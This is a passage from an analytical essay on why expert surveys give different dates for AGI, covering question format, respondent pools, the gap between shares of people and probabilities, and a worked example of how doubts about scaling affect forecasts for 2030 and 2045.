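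This leaves almost no gap for the different performance thresholds to explain, which is odd. AI only had to match a typical human in the attendee survey, but it had to beat the median paid worker in GovAI's. The attendees should therefore have given a clearly earlier date even in the same format.

The order of the questions gave attendees another reason to choose an early date for the 90% scenario. Before reaching that question, the median attendee had estimated that AI could do 60% of tasks by 2028. Someone who has just predicted 60% within ten years will probably not put 90% very far away.

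Either these differences had little effect, or something else hid their effect. Respondents may have read both definitions as roughly "AI can do nearly everything people do" and given little thought to which people the machines had to outperform.

The surveys differ much more on when the milestone becomes 90% likely, which is about 2067 on the attendees' combined curve and 2107 on GovAI's. This gap of about 40 years is poor evidence of a difference in opinion, because the attendees all had to name a year for a 90% chance, while GovAI's 2107 depends heavily on the fitted curve.

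### Different milestones with similar dates

Three surveys of conference authors from 2016 to 2019 put a 50% chance on reaching their milestones by 2061, 2061 and 2060, even though those milestones ranged from AI that can do most professions to AI that can do every task. If respondents had paid close attention to the definitions, the dates should have differed more.

Definitions made a large difference when the same people saw several of them. The attendees expected AI to reach 90% of tasks in 2043 and 99% in 2068. The step from over 90% of tasks to every task is even bigger, but GovAI's respondents, who saw only the first milestone, gave almost the same date as the main series' respondents, who saw only the second.

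The attendees' date for 99% of tasks is also hard to reconcile with the main series. In 2016, respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question gave about 2054 for *every* task. The attendees got the same format two years later, and many of them were AGI specialists, but they gave 2068 for 99% of tasks, which is a slightly easier milestone.

The attendees probably gave different dates for 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks because they answered about them on successive pages. Anyone who thinks the last tasks are the hardest will leave some time between those dates. A person who sees only one milestone has nothing to compare it with and may forecast "human-level AI" as they usually think of it. If so, differences in wording change forecasts a great deal when one survey asks about several milestones, but little when each milestone appears in a separate survey.

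Earlier questions may also help explain why the main series' dates for all tasks and all jobs are so far apart, since only the people asked about jobs had just considered particular occupations. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, which gave the earliest answer. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it, and the organizers extrapolated from that rate of progress. The median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks than to the 93 years for all jobs, although it isn't a forecast for all tasks, since some areas would take longer.

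Walsh's result is harder to explain. His fairly easy milestone and his use of fixed probabilities should both have produced an early date, but his AI experts gave 2061. The cause may be his list of possible answers, which jumped from 2050 to 2075. Someone who would have written 2060 had to choose 2050 or 2075 instead, and the late options may have made a distant date seem more reasonable.

*Forecasting AI Progress* shows the same clustering across a wider set of 19 earlier surveys about human-level AI or AGI, the first from 1972. It reports that every combined forecast fell after 2030, most of them between 2035 and 2050, and that most forecasts since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. It must therefore have left out the American public's forecast of 2026, although two of the paper's authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had produced it.

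Surveys after 2016 probably gave later dates partly because their respondents were different. Small groups from AGI conferences were prominent in the earlier surveys, while the main series, Walsh and GovAI all asked hundreds of conference authors. A reader who plotted all the results by year could mistake this change for researchers becoming more pessimistic.

### Doubting scaling and expecting AGI by 2045

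The AAAI survey's 76% does not necessarily conflict with the main series' 2047. Researchers can doubt that current approaches will reach AGI and still expect AI that can do every task within about 20 years, because the forecast also includes the possibility that AGI arrives by another route.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI. If it is, they give AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2045. If it isn't, someone has to find a new method first, and they give AGI a 40% chance by 2045. Their overall chance is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

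0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%

This person would answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey but give a 50% year slightly before 2045, a little earlier than the main series.

The same person will be much less confident that AGI will arrive by 2030. They might give it a 50% chance by then if scaling is enough, and 5% if it isn't, because four years is little time to invent a new method and build a system with it. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%.

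| Chance that scaling is enough | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 45% |
| 25% | 16% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

Compared with someone who is sure that scaling is enough, the doubter gives AGI a two-thirds lower chance of arriving by 2030 and about a two-fifths lower chance of arriving by 2045. The two drops are similar in percentage points (34 and 37.5), but the doubter can still think AGI by 2045 is more likely than not, while the chance of AGI by 2030 falls to one in six. About three-quarters of the doubter's chance for 2030 comes from the possibility that scaling is enough, compared with less than half of their chance for 2045.

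These numbers are invented, and the result for 2045 depends heavily on the 40%. A researcher who gives new methods only a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2045 gets 30% overall. So a researcher who doubts scaling will predict a late date only if they also doubt that something better will arrive soon. AAAI's published results don't cover how soon researchers expect that.

Some researchers have held both views in public. At the ICLR workshop, the computer scientist Yejin Choi gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She also warned that AI based on scale would have blind spots because it depends too much on data, and advised against putting all efforts into it. Yoshua Bengio said that AI still lacked the reasoning, planning and common sense that AGI needs, but suggested AGI could be a few years to a few decades away.

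Andrew Gordon Wilson, another speaker, held the opposite combination of views. He was impressed by how well language models generalize and thought general intelligence should be achievable, but he also thought it might be more than 100 years before algorithms could propose theories like general relativity. His standard was far higher than that of any survey in the table, so his late date is weak evidence of his opinion of current methods.

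*How Far Are We From AGI* suggests that some of the 37% who expected AGI to take more than 20 years may have been skeptical of the current general approach to AI. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report their reasons. They could also have had a high standard for AGI, like Wilson, or expected chip shortages.

No published survey seems to have asked the same researchers both whether scaling would lead to AGI and when AGI would arrive. The closest is the 2022 survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, in which 83% rejected the statement on scaling and 73% agreed that AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If the same people answered both questions, at least 56% held both views (83 + 73 − 100). The minimum may differ slightly, because each percentage leaves out people who didn't take a side on that question.

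This shows that doubts about scaling and high expectations of AI often went together. It doesn't give a date for AGI, because "this century" allowed for another 78 years and calling a change plausible doesn't mean calling it likely.

Adding one question to an existing survey would settle much more. If the main series asked respondents how likely scaling is to be enough for AGI, its organizers could compare the forecast dates of those who think it likely with those of everyone else. If the worked example is about right, the two groups should give very different probabilities of AGI by 2030, but many of the doubters should still expect it by the middle of the century.

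### Shares of people and probabilities

Readers can also see a conflict where there is none if they mistake a share of people for a probability. They can easily misread "76% of researchers think scaling is unlikely to produce AGI" as "there is a 24% chance that scaling will produce AGI". The 76% figure is little guide to how likely each researcher thinks success is.

If 100 researchers each gave scaling a 40% chance of success, all of them could tick "unlikely". The poll would then show that 100% doubted scaling, even though their average probability of success was 40%.

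The AAAI result allows a wide range of averages. Suppose each of the 76% had in mind a chance between 10% and 40%, and each of the others a chance between 50% and 90%. The average could then be anywhere from about 20% (0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 50%) to 52% (0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 90%).

The poll by Imagining the Digital Future has the same problem, although its respondents were almost evenly divided. If we leave out the 6% who said they didn't know and apply the same ranges to the rest, the average chance of a scientific consensus by 2040 is between about 29% and 64%, which overlaps with most of the AAAI survey's range. The average probabilities in the two surveys could therefore be the same, even though "three-quarters doubt it" sounds very different from "experts are evenly split."

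The two polls also asked about different things, one about a method and the other about what scientists would agree on by 2040. Researchers who still disagree about what AGI means might take years to agree that it exists, so someone could expect AGI in 2037 and still answer "unlikely" to the second poll.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with surveys that report dates. In the attendee survey, the researchers took the median of each person's own 50% date for AI being able to do 90% of tasks. That median was 2043, so about half of the respondents included in it thought AI would more likely than not be able to do this by then.

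The main series' date of 2047 doesn't support a similar statement, because its organizers averaged probabilities. The average would be 50% if everyone gave a 50% chance, but also if 40% of people were certain the milestone would arrive by 2047 and the other 60% gave it a chance of about 17%. In the second case, most people would think the milestone probably won't arrive by then.

The ICLR poll falls in between. If 37% of respondents expected AGI to take more than 20 years and very few of the others said "never", the middle respondent expected it no later than 2044, which is close to the attendees' 2043. But the respondents chose to attend a workshop called "How Far Are We From AGI", so they probably had more in common with the HLAI attendees in Prague than with most authors at large conferences.

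### Disagreements that remain

Some of the remaining differences are due to timing. The main series' date for all tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and a change in question format can't explain this because each round used both formats. In 2023, even respondents who got the fixed-years question put the 50% point 34 years away, which Grace and colleagues point out was closer than the 2022 forecast of 37 years for both formats combined. GovAI's 2060 date therefore reflects opinion before ChatGPT, and it would be misleading to treat it and a 2025 poll as rival forecasts.

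Researchers may have brought their dates forward without becoming convinced that scaling is enough, since most respondents doubted it in both the 2022 and 2025 polls. The polls used different statements and reached different people, so they can't show a trend.

The choice of respondents affects results most when a survey includes company leaders or people at AGI conferences, who give much earlier dates than other researchers. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Fortune (2025) notes that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The leaders' early dates may reflect this financial motive, their knowledge of unreleased models, or both.

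It is less clear whether ordinary company staff differ from academics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of university researchers, which fits poorly with the idea that industry researchers are simply more enthusiastic. The company researchers also weren't drawn only from the few companies that build the largest models.

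The attendee survey provides weak evidence that forecasts vary with respondents' jobs. Its regression appears to use company founders as the comparison group. Researchers expected to wait about twice as long as founders for AI that can do half of all paid tasks, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). For 99% of tasks, the difference almost disappeared. GovAI also found no significant difference between academics and others.

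Seniority doesn't seem to matter much either. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored an invitation to the main series said such surveys probably attract more junior people, who get fewer emails. But in GovAI's survey, citation counts didn't significantly predict the dates people gave.

AAAI's community could have its own reasons for caution. According to the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report, AI went through several "winters", when interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and the field learned to leave speculation about the future to others, such as philosophers. Researchers who learned this lesson may be reluctant to call any route to AGI likely. However, the AAAI conference was another of the four venues that the main series added in 2023, and authors from those venues gave much the same answers as everyone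 else. Any special caution among AAAI's members must therefore be weaker among those who publish at its conference, or affect their views on scaling more than the dates they predict for AGI.

Many respondents may also not have thought carefully about their answers. Thomas Dietterich, a member of AAAI's panel, told Scientific American that he doubted most people answering these surveys were doing a careful risk analysis. He was talking about risk, but the effect of question format suggests that most didn't think carefully about dates either.

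*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research institute RAND, is the broadest published attempt to explain the disagreement. It compares surveys with prediction markets and with models based on trends in computing power, both of which now give central estimates in the 2030s. It concludes that different definitions cause only some of the disagreement, and that the framing of a question can move the predicted date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In GovAI's survey and the 2023 round of the main series, the difference between question formats was larger, at about 20 and 17 years respectively.

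The review also wrongly explains the late date for the automation of all jobs in the main series by saying that this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question about jobs included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", as did the question about tasks. Different requirements about adoption therefore can't explain the gap of about 70 years between tasks and jobs, although some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Large language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and its human authors directed, checked and revised it.

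More importantly, the review finds that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Better survey design wouldn't remove that disagreement. According to the review, the main points in dispute include the limits of scaling and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research itself.

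Researchers in the main series were also divided on that last point. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. A researcher who thinks today's methods fall short, but expects AI to speed up the search for better ones, has good reason to give AGI more than a 40% chance by 2045.
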